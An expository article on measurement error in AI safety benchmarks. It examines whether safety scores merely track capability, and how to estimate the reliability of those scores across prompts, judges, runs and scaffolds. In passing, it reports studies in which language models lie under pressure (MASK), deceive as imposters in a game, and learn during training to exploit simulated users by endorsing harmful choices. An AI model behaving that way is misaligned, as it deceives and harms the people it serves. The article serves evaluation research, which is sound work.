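# Measurement error in claims that safety benchmarks merely track capability

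## The claim that safety benchmarks track capability, and how it is tested

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring a model's answers. Capability benchmarks test what a model knows and can do in areas such as exam subjects, arithmetic and common-sense reasoning. Safety benchmarks test properties related to harm, such as whether a model lies, flatters its user, repeats stereotypes or helps with a crime. If a new model scores higher on a safety benchmark than the model it replaces, that could mean it is safer or only that it is more capable.

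Safety and capability are hard to tell apart because many safety tests reward knowledge. TruthfulQA, for instance, has 817 questions on subjects about which people often hold false beliefs. A model that has learnt more facts will answer more of the questions correctly, however inclined it is to deceive. Capability can also make a model seem less safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, gives the example of GPT-5, which an evaluator may judge less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design a weapon.

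The standard test for this overlap comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study led from the Center for AI Safety. "Safetywashing" is their term for presenting capability gains as safety gains. They distrusted verbal arguments about which safety properties are separate from intelligence, because plausible arguments exist on both sides of nearly every case. So they ranked a few dozen models by capability and checked whether that ranking predicted how the models ranked on safety.

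### How to compute a capabilities correlation

Ren and colleagues tested 26 open chat models, which are language models tuned to follow instructions and hold a conversation. They ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Falcon 180B and Mixtral 8x22B. Each model took 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic in words) and HellaSwag (picking the sensible continuation of a passage). The scores formed a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.

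The columns have different scales, so the next step is to standardise them: shift and stretch each one until its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and it measures how far apart the models lie. Principal component analysis then searches for 12 weights, with squares that add up to 1, that spread the models out as widely as possible along a single scale. With z₁ to z₁₂ for a model's standardised results and w₁ to w₁₂ for the weights, the capability score is

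capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

This single capability score captured 70.8% of the variance in the table. Each of the 12 standardised columns has a variance of 1, so the total is 12, and the score accounts for about 8.5 of that. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, it would account for little more than 1, at least in a large pool of models. The scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

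Then came the safety benchmarks. Ren and colleagues turned each score round where necessary, so that higher always meant safer, and computed its Spearman correlation with the capability score. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two sets of scores move together. Spearman's version uses only ranks: number the models from lowest to highest on each score, take the difference d between each model's two ranks, and compute

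ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and no two models tie. A ρ of 1 means the same order on both scores, −1 the reverse order, and values near 0 no tendency either way. Ren and colleagues call the result the capabilities correlation and print it as a percentage. Their "82.2%" is therefore a correlation of 0.822 and not a share of anything.

As a cross-check, they replaced the capability score with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They had compute estimates for 21 of the 26 models.

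### The results

The table lists seven of the benchmarks to show the range. The last column is based on 22 chat models and 14 capability benchmarks. It comes from the shorter version of the study, which Ren and colleagues published in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation | Correlation with compute | Capabilities correlation, NeurIPS version |
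|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% | 80% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% | 83% |
| MT-Bench | answers that people would prefer, graded by a language model | 78.7% | 79.8% | – |
| Discrim-Eval | equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% | 40% |
| CrowS-Pairs | not favouring stereotyped sentences | 28.5% | 2.8% | 18% |
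| MACHIAVELLI | restraint in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% | +48% |
| Sycophancy | not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% | −73% |

These figures describe open models from 2023 and 2024, which current systems have long overtaken, so today's models would probably give different numbers. Overall, around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with general capability, including tests of human preference, truthfulness and moral knowledge. Tests of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) mostly did not. On WMDP, the correlations were strongly negative, between −81% and −88%, as one would expect of a test that penalises knowledge useful for building weapons.

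The most convincing case concerns calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Ren and colleagues scored the same models' answers to MMLU with two calibration measures. The Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of 20.1%. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right, so across models of very different strength it mostly measures accuracy. Most of the other figures have no such explanation. Even the 20.1% is uncertain, because the same error measure gave 38.6% on a set of medical questions and 47.9% on a set about everyday physics. The difference may come from the questions or from chance, and the correlations alone are not enough to tell which.

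Between the two versions of the study, the high correlations hardly change, the CrowS-Pairs correlation drops by ten points, and the MACHIAVELLI correlations change sign. The sign change is probably not noise, because all three MACHIAVELLI correlations are nearly the same size in both versions (power-seeking, for example, is −46.1% in one and +46% in the other). It looks more like a difference in which end of the scale was counted as safe. The change in BBQ Ambiguous, a bias test, is harder to explain. Its correlation among chat models was −37.3% in one version and +29% in the other, but among base models, which have had no chat tuning, it was 30.8% and 25%.

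### The two inferences

Ren and colleagues gave two reference points for what counts as a high correlation. Mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests built to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%, and the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They argued that a safety benchmark whose correlation with capability reaches such values is not empirically distinct from capability. They treated any correlation below 40% as low.

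From these numbers they drew two inferences, and the rest of the subject turns on them:

- high correlation, so it measures capability;
- low correlation, so it measures something distinct.

Both appear in their description of the method, though the one about high correlation is qualified with "likely". They also cautioned that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, a caveat that later readers have sometimes dropped. In the NeurIPS version, they named a possible cause of low correlation, "insufficient data to detect small changes in progress". This is very close to the problem of noise, but they did not correct the correlations for it.

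One difficulty that has nothing to do with noise is the word "low". Ren and colleagues at times count the sycophancy benchmark among the low correlations, because −66.8% is a small number on a scale that ends at 100. This suits their purpose, since no developer can advertise a bigger model as progress on a score that falls with size, but it doesn't show that the benchmark measures something distinct from capability. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two rankings have in common, which for sycophancy is 45%. Capability therefore predicts this score rather well, with more capable models scoring lower. For CrowS-Pairs the shared part is 8%, which leaves 92% of the variance in ranks that capability does not account for. Anyone who concludes from this low correlation that CrowS-Pairs measures something distinct is assuming that the 92% reflects real differences between models.

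A high correlation between a safety benchmark and capability doesn't establish that the benchmark measures only capability. The correlation also depends on which models are tested, and the makers of the most capable models may also have done the most safety training. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Ren and colleagues report that scores on a test of refusing to assist cyberattacks had a correlation with capability of −0.25 among base models and +0.55 among chat models. Tuning had made the more capable models refuse more. Ren and colleagues welcome such changes and recommend looking for training methods that raise the correlation, so that the safety property improves by itself as models grow. A high correlation can therefore mean either that a benchmark never measured safety or that safety training worked, and distinguishing the two requires other evidence, not just better statistics.

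The recommendations all depend on the capabilities correlation. Researchers who create new safety benchmarks should report it and aim to keep it low. Developers should not claim to have made a model safer based on a benchmark with a high correlation. Researchers should also spend more of their time on benchmarks with low correlations, on the reasoning that scaling up models will improve scores on the others. Under this advice, a benchmark that looks distinct from capability only because its scores are noisy would attract effort it does not deserve.

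### Later uses of the inferences

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, applied the same reasoning to honesty. It asked each model a factual question neutrally, to find out what the model believed, and then put it in a situation that gave it a reason to say something else. A statement that contradicted the model's own belief counted as a lie. Across 27 models, the correlation with training compute was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty. The team concluded that high honesty scores probably come from design choices and fine-tuning rather than from capability alone. The results support the claim that scale alone does not make models more honest, but honesty, like sycophancy, was still correlated with scale.

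Such a benchmark's reputation then spreads to other papers. *Lies We Can See* (2026), a study of deception among AI agents in a game with a hidden imposter, describes MASK honesty as a "comparatively pure measure" of resistance to deception under pressure, because MASK is designed to separate honesty from accuracy. The researchers compared 12 models' honesty scores with their success as imposters. They expected honest models to do badly, but GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini did not fit that pattern, and they sensibly drew no conclusion.

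Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, rely more heavily on the results. They took 11 of the original chat models and seven safety measures from the original study, most of them weakly correlated with capability, and tested whether the scores predict how a model behaves after further training. The training rewarded models for pleasing simulated users, some of whom wanted to hear that a harmful choice was a good idea. Most of the scores did not predict which models learnt to exploit those users. Eshuijs and colleagues read this as an extension of the safetywashing critique, in which benchmarks that do not merely measure capability also fail to measure safety. That may be right, but a score that consists largely of noise would also fail to predict behaviour, and with 11 models it is hard to tell which explanation is correct.

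The safety benchmarks' one success is also doubtful. In a setting where users asked for advice on a risky step, harmful exploitation had a correlation of −0.87 with the sycophancy score and +0.90 with the capability score. Since sycophancy scores fall as capability rises, the sycophancy benchmark may have predicted the outcome only because it tracks capability.

Other researchers have gone beyond single correlations. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) adjusted AI agents' scores on safety tests for their results on knowledge tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks with one another.

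### True scores, noise and reliability

All the correlations above come from observed scores, which would differ on another occasion. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and rewording the prompt can change the answer. When a second model acts as judge, it makes mistakes. In a check of 150 MASK examples, the automatic pipeline agreed with human labels in 86.4% of cases. The questions are also a selection from many that would have worked equally well.

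A model's *true score* is the average score it would get over all repetitions of the measurement that count as equivalent. *Measurement error*, or noise, is the difference between the observed score and the true score. A benchmark with no noise can still measure the wrong thing. For example, if TruthfulQA rewards factual knowledge, it does so on every repetition, so that reward is part of the true score.

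*Reliability* is the share of the variance of observed scores, across models, that comes from true scores. A small invented example shows how it works. Four models, in ascending order of capability, take a safety test:

| Model | Capability rank | True score | Error | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 58 | −2 | 56 |
| B | 2 | 66 | +6 | 72 |
| C | 3 | 74 | −6 | 68 |
| D | 4 | 82 | +2 | 84 |

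The true and observed scores both have a mean of 70. The true scores lie 12, 4, 4 and 12 points from it, so their variance is (144 + 16 + 16 + 144) / 4 = 80. The errors have a variance of 20, and the observed scores have a variance of 100. The observed variance equals the sum of the other two because the errors in this example are unrelated to the true scores. Reliability is 80/100, or 0.8.

The true scores rise in step with capability, so their capabilities correlation, which is a rank correlation, is exactly 1. In the observed scores, B and C have swapped places. Each is off by one rank, so Σd² is 2 and the formula gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, which equals the reliability only by coincidence. Measurement error has made a test that follows capability perfectly appear to follow it imperfectly. Charles Spearman, the psychologist behind the rank correlation, published a correction for this effect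 in 1904.

Reliability depends on the models as well as on the test. If the errors stay the same but the four models' true scores are closer together, at 67, 69, 71 and 73, the variance of the true scores falls from 80 to 5 while that of the errors stays at 20. Reliability then drops to 5/25, or 0.2, although the test is as precise as before. Ren and colleagues noticed that scores on MACHIAVELLI barely changed from one model to the next. Unless the benchmark's noise is very small, much of the ranking used to calculate its correlation with capability may be due to chance.

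Random noise in safety scores weakens their measured correlation with capability, so a benchmark can fall below the 40% threshold even when its true scores track capability closely. Errors that affect both scores in the same direction can make the correlation misleadingly high. For example, if both tests use a multiple-choice format that some models have trouble with, those models will score too low on both, and the measured scores will agree more than the true scores do.

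## Estimating how reliable a benchmark score is

Researchers cannot compute reliability directly because they cannot observe true scores, but they can estimate it by measuring the same models more than once. The more consistently these measurements rank the models, the more of the spread in scores comes from differences in true scores rather than noise. The usual estimators of reliability all measure this consistency.

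### Replicates and fixed conditions

The estimated reliability of a benchmark score depends on which repetitions count as equivalent. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) offers a test for features of the measurement that could have been different, such as the wording of the instructions. If the reported result does not specify the wording, and any wording could stand in for any other, then each wording is a replicate and the differences between their scores are noise. A feature that the result does specify is a fixed condition. For example, "zero-shot accuracy" is the share of questions a model gets right without first seeing solved examples, so having no examples is part of what the score means.

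Treating a fixed condition as noise can hide a real result. On ARC-Easy, a set of 2,365 multiple-choice questions, Li and Ni found that Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points without solved examples and lost by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two conditions puts Qwen 6.4 points ahead, a gap that matches neither. They advise researchers to decide which features are fixed and which are noise before analysing the data, and to treat doubtful features as fixed.

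The table applies their test to five sources of noise. A scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps.

| Source | A replicate is | A score that fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | another sample of similar questions | "score on these 400 requests" |
| Runs | another run with the same settings | "result in last year's contest" |
| Prompt | another wording of the same instructions | "zero-shot accuracy" |
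| Judge | another competent judge, or other wording of its instructions | "score as graded by GPT-4" |
| Scaffold | other software for the same tasks | "score inside this coding product" |

Whether variation in scores counts as noise depends on the claim. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measured how much scores change when developers retrain a small model with different random starting values or with the training data in a different order. This variation is noise for a claim about a training recipe, but not for a claim about one released model, because the retrained versions are different models.

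### Which noise affects a correlation

In a capabilities correlation the units are models, so what matters is whether noise changes how models compare with one another. Write the score of model m on replicate r as

score = μ + a(m) + b(r) + e(m,r)

Here μ is the overall average, a(m) is how far the model's true score lies from it, b(r) is a shift that the replicate gives to every model, and e(m,r) is whatever is left. A judge that takes ten points off every model changes only b(r) and leaves the correlation with capability the same, but taking ten points off only some models changes e(m,r) and lowers reliability.

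The four invented models from the earlier example show the difference. Run 1 gives their observed scores from that example, run 2 is a second measurement, and the last column is run 2 graded by a judge who scores ten points lower.

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 2, harsher judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56 | 60 | 50 |
| B | 72 | 64 | 54 |
| C | 68 | 76 | 66 |
| D | 84 | 80 | 70 |

The standard estimator for such data is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. With K scores per model, let MSB be K times the variance of the models' averages, and let MSW be the average variance of the K scores within one model. (Both variances use the sample version, which divides by one less than the number of values.) Then

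ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (K − 1) × MSW)

The models' averages over runs 1 and 2 are 58, 68, 72 and 82, so MSB is 197.3. MSW is 20. The ICC is therefore 177.3/217.3, or 0.82. This is close to the reliability of 0.8 in the earlier example, but with only four models, the close match is luck.

When the harsher judge replaces run 2, MSW rises to 70 and the ICC falls to 0.48, even though the differences between models stay the same. This version of the ICC counts shifts shared by all models as noise. A second version first subtracts each run's average, then uses the remaining disagreement, called MSE, in place of MSW. It gives 0.76 with either judge. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) reports both kinds of ICC, calling the first absolute agreement and the second consistency. Correcting a correlation with capabilities requires consistency, while checking whether a model refuses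 95% of harmful requests requires absolute agreement.

Averaging several replicates reduces the noise. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of K replicates when a single one has reliability ρ:

reliability of the average = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

If single runs have a reliability of 0.82, the average of two runs has a reliability of 0.90. Correcting a correlation for measurement error has to use the reliability of the scores in that correlation, whether they are single runs or averages.

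### The sample of questions

If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the variance of that share, from the luck of which questions the benchmark contains, is about

p(1 − p) / n

If a model gets 60% of TruthfulQA's 817 questions right, its score has a variance of 0.24/817, which is a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. On 100 questions, the standard error would be 4.9 points. Suppose the observed scores in a pool of models have a standard deviation of 10 points, and therefore a variance of 100. The squared standard error is about 3 for the long test and 24 for the short one, so the reliabilities are 1 − 3/100 = 0.97 and 1 − 24/100 = 0.76.

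This formula usually overstates the noise in comparisons between models, because all the models answer the same questions and an unlucky draw of hard ones lowers every score together. But the formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and they often come in groups, such as several about one passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for these groups could more than triple the standard errors on popular benchmarks. Even the adjusted standard errors are too small when there are only a few groups, a problem that *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) raises for benchmarks that draw on two to ten sources.

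Split-half correlation avoids these assumptions by using the models' actual scores. An evaluator randomly divides the questions into two halves, scores every model on each half, and correlates the two sets of scores across models. This estimates the reliability of a test half as long, and the Spearman–Brown formula with K = 2 converts it to an estimate for the full test. Questions that belong together should go into the same half, because otherwise the chance errors they share would inflate the correlation.

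Cronbach's alpha does much the same without depending on one particular split. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) gives it in two forms. For a test with k parts,

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the parts / variance of the total)

If the parts rank the models alike, their differences add up, and the variance of the total is much larger than the sum of the separate variances. When the parts have equal variances, alpha depends only on k and on the mean correlation r between parts:

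alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula again, with each part of the test as a replicate.

These methods count every difference between the parts as noise, so the parts have to measure the same thing. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a test of how well models judge their own knowledge, has six tracks. Across 20 models, scores on three of the tracks correlated at 0.51 with scores on the other three, which the Spearman–Brown formula raises to 0.68, and alpha was 0.54. The designers expected, based on research on humans, that the tracks would measure partly different skills. If they do, some of the disagreement between tracks reflects real differences between skills, and the battery's scores contain less noise than the alpha of 0.54 suggests. Splitting each track at random between the two halves would have given a cleaner estimate.

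### Repeated runs

The randomness in a model's choice of words matters most for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, because one early choice can change every later step. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, from three models in two scaffolds. A system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove the randomness.

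How much this noise affects reliability depends on how far apart the models' true scores are. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points (a variance of 2.25), reliability is 0.98 for models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, but 0.64 if that standard deviation is 2 points. Researchers with a different pool of models can reuse the study's estimate of the noise within each system, at least on the same benchmark, but they need to estimate the spread of true scores in their own pool.

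Other studies report an ICC directly, and its meaning depends on which units were compared. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents scientific tasks under 432 configurations, which combined three Qwen models with different amounts of information, time and other settings, and ran each configuration five times per task. A single run had a reliability of 0.39, or 0.46 excluding runs that made no genuine attempt. In 42% of cases, the agent finished the task in some of the five runs but not others. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging five runs raises the reliability from 0.46 to 0.81. These figures measure how well scores separate configurations, which differed more because of the information given to the agent than because of the choice of model, so they aren't the reliability of differences between models.

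Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, had search agents answer most questions 64 times each. On GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use, they found intraclass correlations (ICCs) between 0.30 and 0.77. They calculated these across questions, so an ICC of 0.77 means that an agent fairly consistently succeeds on the same questions and fails on the same others. Two agents could both do that and still have identical total scores, and the benchmark could not then separate them. The result therefore doesn't directly apply to a correlation across models.

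Their advice on spending a budget is more useful. With n questions and T runs of each, the variance of an agent's average score is

(variance between questions)/n + (variance between runs)/(nT)

Adding questions reduces the error from variation both between questions and between repeated runs, while adding runs per question reduces only the latter. If the variance between questions is five times the variance between runs, using 400 attempts on 100 questions with four runs each gives a standard error 68% smaller than using them on ten questions with 40 runs each. The advantage is smaller when comparing models on the same questions, because the models then share much of the variance between questions.

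Agreement between runs can also be very high. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found correlations of at least 0.965 between runs of a questionnaire, with the 25 models as units, and alphas between 0.93 and 0.97. The paper cautions that stability between runs describes these 25 models and does not show that the questionnaire would measure the same traits in new models.

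### Prompt wording

Rewording a prompt can change scores considerably without changing how models rank. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) therefore measures both the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across a set of prompts and the average rank correlation between model rankings from different prompts. Only the rank correlation describes differences between models, and it is close to the reliability of scores from a single prompt.

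The share of noise attributed to the prompt depends heavily on which prompts count as equivalent. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, asked three models MMLU questions with four wordings of the instructions. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, and all effects involving wording together made up 2.7% of the variance in the estimated accuracy, against about 80% for the choice of questions. He had also tried a fifth wording that left out the request to answer with a letter, and many responses to it were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those as wrong would have raised the share due to prompts to 70%. Messing excluded the fifth wording on the ground that replicates must keep the task, answer format and scoring the same. That seems right, but a benchmark whose makers had happened to choose that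 wording would have produced a full table of poor scores. As with most such decompositions, these are shares of the error in an average accuracy, not of the differences between models.

By the same reasoning, answer format is a fixed condition. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. With the open-ended versions, measured safety was 4.8 points higher on the bias test BBQ and 19.6 points higher on a sycophancy test, while accuracy on MMLU was 9.2 points lower. A pattern matcher scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps can't be attributed to format alone. Averaging over formats as if they were rewordings would mix different measurements.

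### The judge

A model used as a judge can give different verdicts when asked the same question again. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two judges 50 times each which of two responses was better, on 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. He deliberately picked pairs of similar quality, so the usual rate is probably lower. The rate also applies to individual pairs, and random flips largely cancel out over hundreds of questions. A judge's consistent preferences for some models over others reduce reliability across models more, and rerunning the same judge can't reveal them. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) similarly argues that agreement between runs supports conclusions only about the judge and prompt used.

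In a study of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, Messing took 141 responses that four models had given to 36 of its prompts and had three judges decide whether each response was safe. Differences between the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated safe rate. Differences between responses added 20.8%, disagreement about particular responses 16.7%, and the way judges reacted to different wordings of their instructions 12.4%. The 43.8% is a serious problem for a claim such as "94% of responses are safe", because another set of judges might give a noticeably different percentage. However, it gives no information about which model is safest, since a stricter judge lowers the safe rates of all four models and the analysis pools their responses without estimating whether some judges are harder on some models.

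Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, scored six models separately on their responses to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the responses under 12 wordings of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Depending on the wording, it marked between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful, a range of 24.2 points. Rewording within a single style of instruction changed this share by up to 20.1 points. The order of the models changed little, however. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of models appear in the same order in two rankings, averaged 0.89.

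Zhang's published table of rates is detailed enough for an estimate of reliability. An analysis of variance splits the rates into a part for the model, a part for the wording and a remainder that reorders models. In squared percentage points, these come to about 77.1, 16.2 and 13.3. A single wording therefore has a reliability of

- 77.1 / (77.1 + 13.3) = 0.85 for comparing models
- 77.1 / (77.1 + 16.2 + 13.3) = 0.72 for absolute levels

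The first figure applies to a correlation, and averaging two wordings would raise it to 0.92. Strict wordings add more than 20 points to DeepSeek's rate and almost nothing to GPT-4.1's, which stays between 3% and 5%. Part of the remaining error therefore widens the gaps between models more than it changes their order, and a rank correlation is less sensitive to that. However, each model answered each request only once, so the estimate leaves out noise from rerunning the models. It is also based on only six models, which is very few.

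Wording can matter much more when the models are close in performance. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ranked four models under five paraphrases of the judge's instructions. For correctness on SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, tau averaged only 0.18, and Qwen3.6-Plus ranked anywhere from first to fourth. Tau is again calculated across models, and this study had only four.

### Several sources at once

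Generalizability theory, a framework from educational testing, estimates all these sources together. Its first step is to have every judge grade every model on every question, preferably several times. An analysis of variance then gives a component for each source and for each combination of sources. The components that matter for comparing models are the ones that involve the model. With σ²(m) for the variance of true scores, nᵢ questions, nⱼ judges and nᵣ repeated gradings, the noise in a model's average score is

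noise = σ²(m×question)/nᵢ + σ²(m×judge)/nⱼ + σ²(m×question×judge)/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²(rest)/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ)

and the reliability, which the theory calls the generalizability coefficient, is σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + noise). The component for judges alone doesn't appear, since a judge's general strictness shifts everyone. In the second step, the researcher puts other values of nᵢ, nⱼ and nᵣ into the formula to see what a different design would achieve.

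Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, points out that adding questions does not reduce the second term, σ²(m×judge)/nⱼ. With one judge, reliability therefore can never exceed σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(m×judge)), however long the test. He measured this ceiling with 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each). Up to nine judges graded the systems' answers three times on a scale from 0 to 5.

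On MT-Bench questions, the estimated ceiling on a single judge's reliability was 0.798 with the six current-generation judges. By this estimate, one judge would fall just short of the conventional standard of 0.8 with any number of questions, while five judges would reach it with 30. The 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so one judge might be able to reach the standard. The choice of judges matters more than this small shortfall. Adding an outdated judge, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate lowered the ceiling to 0.60. With the original six, the ceiling was 0.92 on Arena-Hard and 0.83 on AlpacaEval 2.

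This study bears directly on differences between the systems tested, rather than between models. When Anand treated the 14 models as the units, the nine-judge ceiling for MT-Bench fell from 0.60 to 0.40, because much of the difference between systems came from their prompt configurations. Reliability is probably higher in the pool that Ren and colleagues used to correlate MT-Bench with capability, which ranged from very small models to large ones.

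When the judges compared each response with a fixed rival's instead of scoring it, the ceiling rose to 0.986, although that estimate rests on 11 systems. In these comparisons, however, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. Presenting each pair in both orders removes most of this bias.

Anand also found that repeating requests can understate noise. At first, 99.8% of his repeated gradings were identical because the server had stored the earlier answer and sent it again, which made the judge look almost perfectly reliable.

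### The scaffold

For agents, the scaffold can change the score as much as the model does. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined the public SWE-bench leaderboard, where the same model often appears in several scaffolds. The median gap between a model's best and worst entries was 15.6 percentage points, compared with 5.4 points when a team resubmitted the same scaffold with the same model. Different teams put different amounts of work into their entries, so the scaffolds may not account for the whole gap.

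A wide range in a model's scores across scaffolds does not show whether the ranking of models changes. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. One model's success rate varied by up to 27 percentage points, but the ReAct scaffold was the worst for all three models, so much of the effect was common to them. Each model and scaffold combination was tested on 15 tasks, so 27 points is a difference of four tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that changing the scaffold roughly preserved the ranking, and argues that a scaffold is unlikely to lift a weak model above a much stronger one on a hard test.

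The best direct evidence comes from *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which estimated how far different scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models on the same tasks. Agreement was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, with an interval from almost 0 to 0.58 for OnlineMind2Web. The scaffold therefore hardly affects which model looks best on some benchmarks but may determine it on others. The study recommends treating scaffolds as replicates if the claim is about the model, and as part of what is being measured if it is about a finished product.

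Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents at a computer's command line, covered 17 models and six scaffolds. This noise, the part of the scaffold's effect that differs from model to model, had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. If the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability for a single scaffold would be 100/(100 + 12.25), or 0.89, before counting any other noise. That is high enough for a correlation but not for ranking models that are next to each other on the leaderboard. The published intervals separated four of the 16 neighbouring pairs, but none when the scaffold noise was included.

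The same scaffold can raise one model's safety score and lower another's. Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and in three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations. Two of the scaffolds lowered average safety by only 0.8 points. The third, map-reduce, splits a task among several copies of the model and combines their answers. It lowered average safety by 7.3 points, but on the sycophancy test Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. Such changes reorder the models, so they would count as noise if scaffolds were replicates, meaning repeated measurements of the same thing. Map-reduce probably isn't a replicate, because it removed the answer options from most of the copies' prompts, so those copies were no longer taking a multiple-choice test.

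### Averages of several safety benchmarks

Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single safety score that averages all four benchmarks, which cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and unnecessary refusals. He used five models, leaving out one that lacked usable sycophancy results. The generalizability coefficient was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval rules out very little, and he concludes only that such an average is not a sound basis for deciding whether to release a model. Without the sycophancy test, the estimate was 0.58, with an interval that also started at 0.

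The coefficient concerns differences between models, but its low value does not mean that the four benchmarks are individually noisy. Gringras treated benchmarks as replicates, so a model that is both truthful and sycophantic counts as an inconsistent measurement of one trait. This kind of variation, in which models' relative scores depend on the benchmark, made up 58.8% of the variance. Treating it as noise is right for a claim about "safety" in general, but a capabilities correlation for TruthfulQA concerns only that benchmark, so differences between benchmarks are not noise in that case.

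Wang and colleagues found something similar among agent-safety benchmarks, where the median correlation between two benchmarks was only 0.22. If 0.22 were also the mean, an average of four such benchmarks would have an alpha of 4 × 0.22 / (1 + 3 × 0.22), or 0.53. Gringras projects a similar coefficient, 0.51, for a design with eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks correlate too weakly for their average to measure one thing well.

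### The reliability of the capability score

Capability benchmarks agree much better. The 12 that Ren and colleagues used had a mean correlation of 0.675 with one another among chat models. Treating each benchmark as a replicate gives

alpha = 12 × 0.675 / (1 + 11 × 0.675) = 8.1 / 8.425 = 0.96

This alpha is for a plain average of the standardised results, but the capability score weights them using a principal component analysis. The formula for a score weighted this way is k/(k − 1) × (1 − 1/λ), where λ is the variance of the component. With k = 12 and λ = 8.5, it also gives 0.96. The capability score is therefore probably far less noisy than most safety scores. With the same mean correlation, the reliability would be 0.89 for four benchmarks and 0.675 for one.

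The calculation treats anything specific to one benchmark as noise, including real skills that only that benchmark tests. It treats anything the benchmarks share as true score, including errors that affect several of them alike. The figure of 0.96 describes how well the score would agree with one from 12 other benchmarks of the same sort.

High internal agreement doesn't even show that the benchmarks measure a single ability. For example, 12 benchmarks, six of knowledge and six of coding, could have correlations of 0.9 within each group and zero between the groups. Of the 66 pairs, 30 lie within a group, so the mean correlation would be 0.41 and alpha would be 0.89. The average score would look highly reliable, even though it mixes two unrelated skills and measures neither well.

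Alpha also cannot show what the designers left out. The 12 benchmarks consist of exam questions, mathematics, logic puzzles, common-sense reasoning and predicting the last word of a passage. None of them requires a model to use tools or carry out a long task, and adding another exam would raise alpha without covering either. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in ten common benchmarks across 156 models, and interpreted this partly as a sign that many benchmarks test the same thing.

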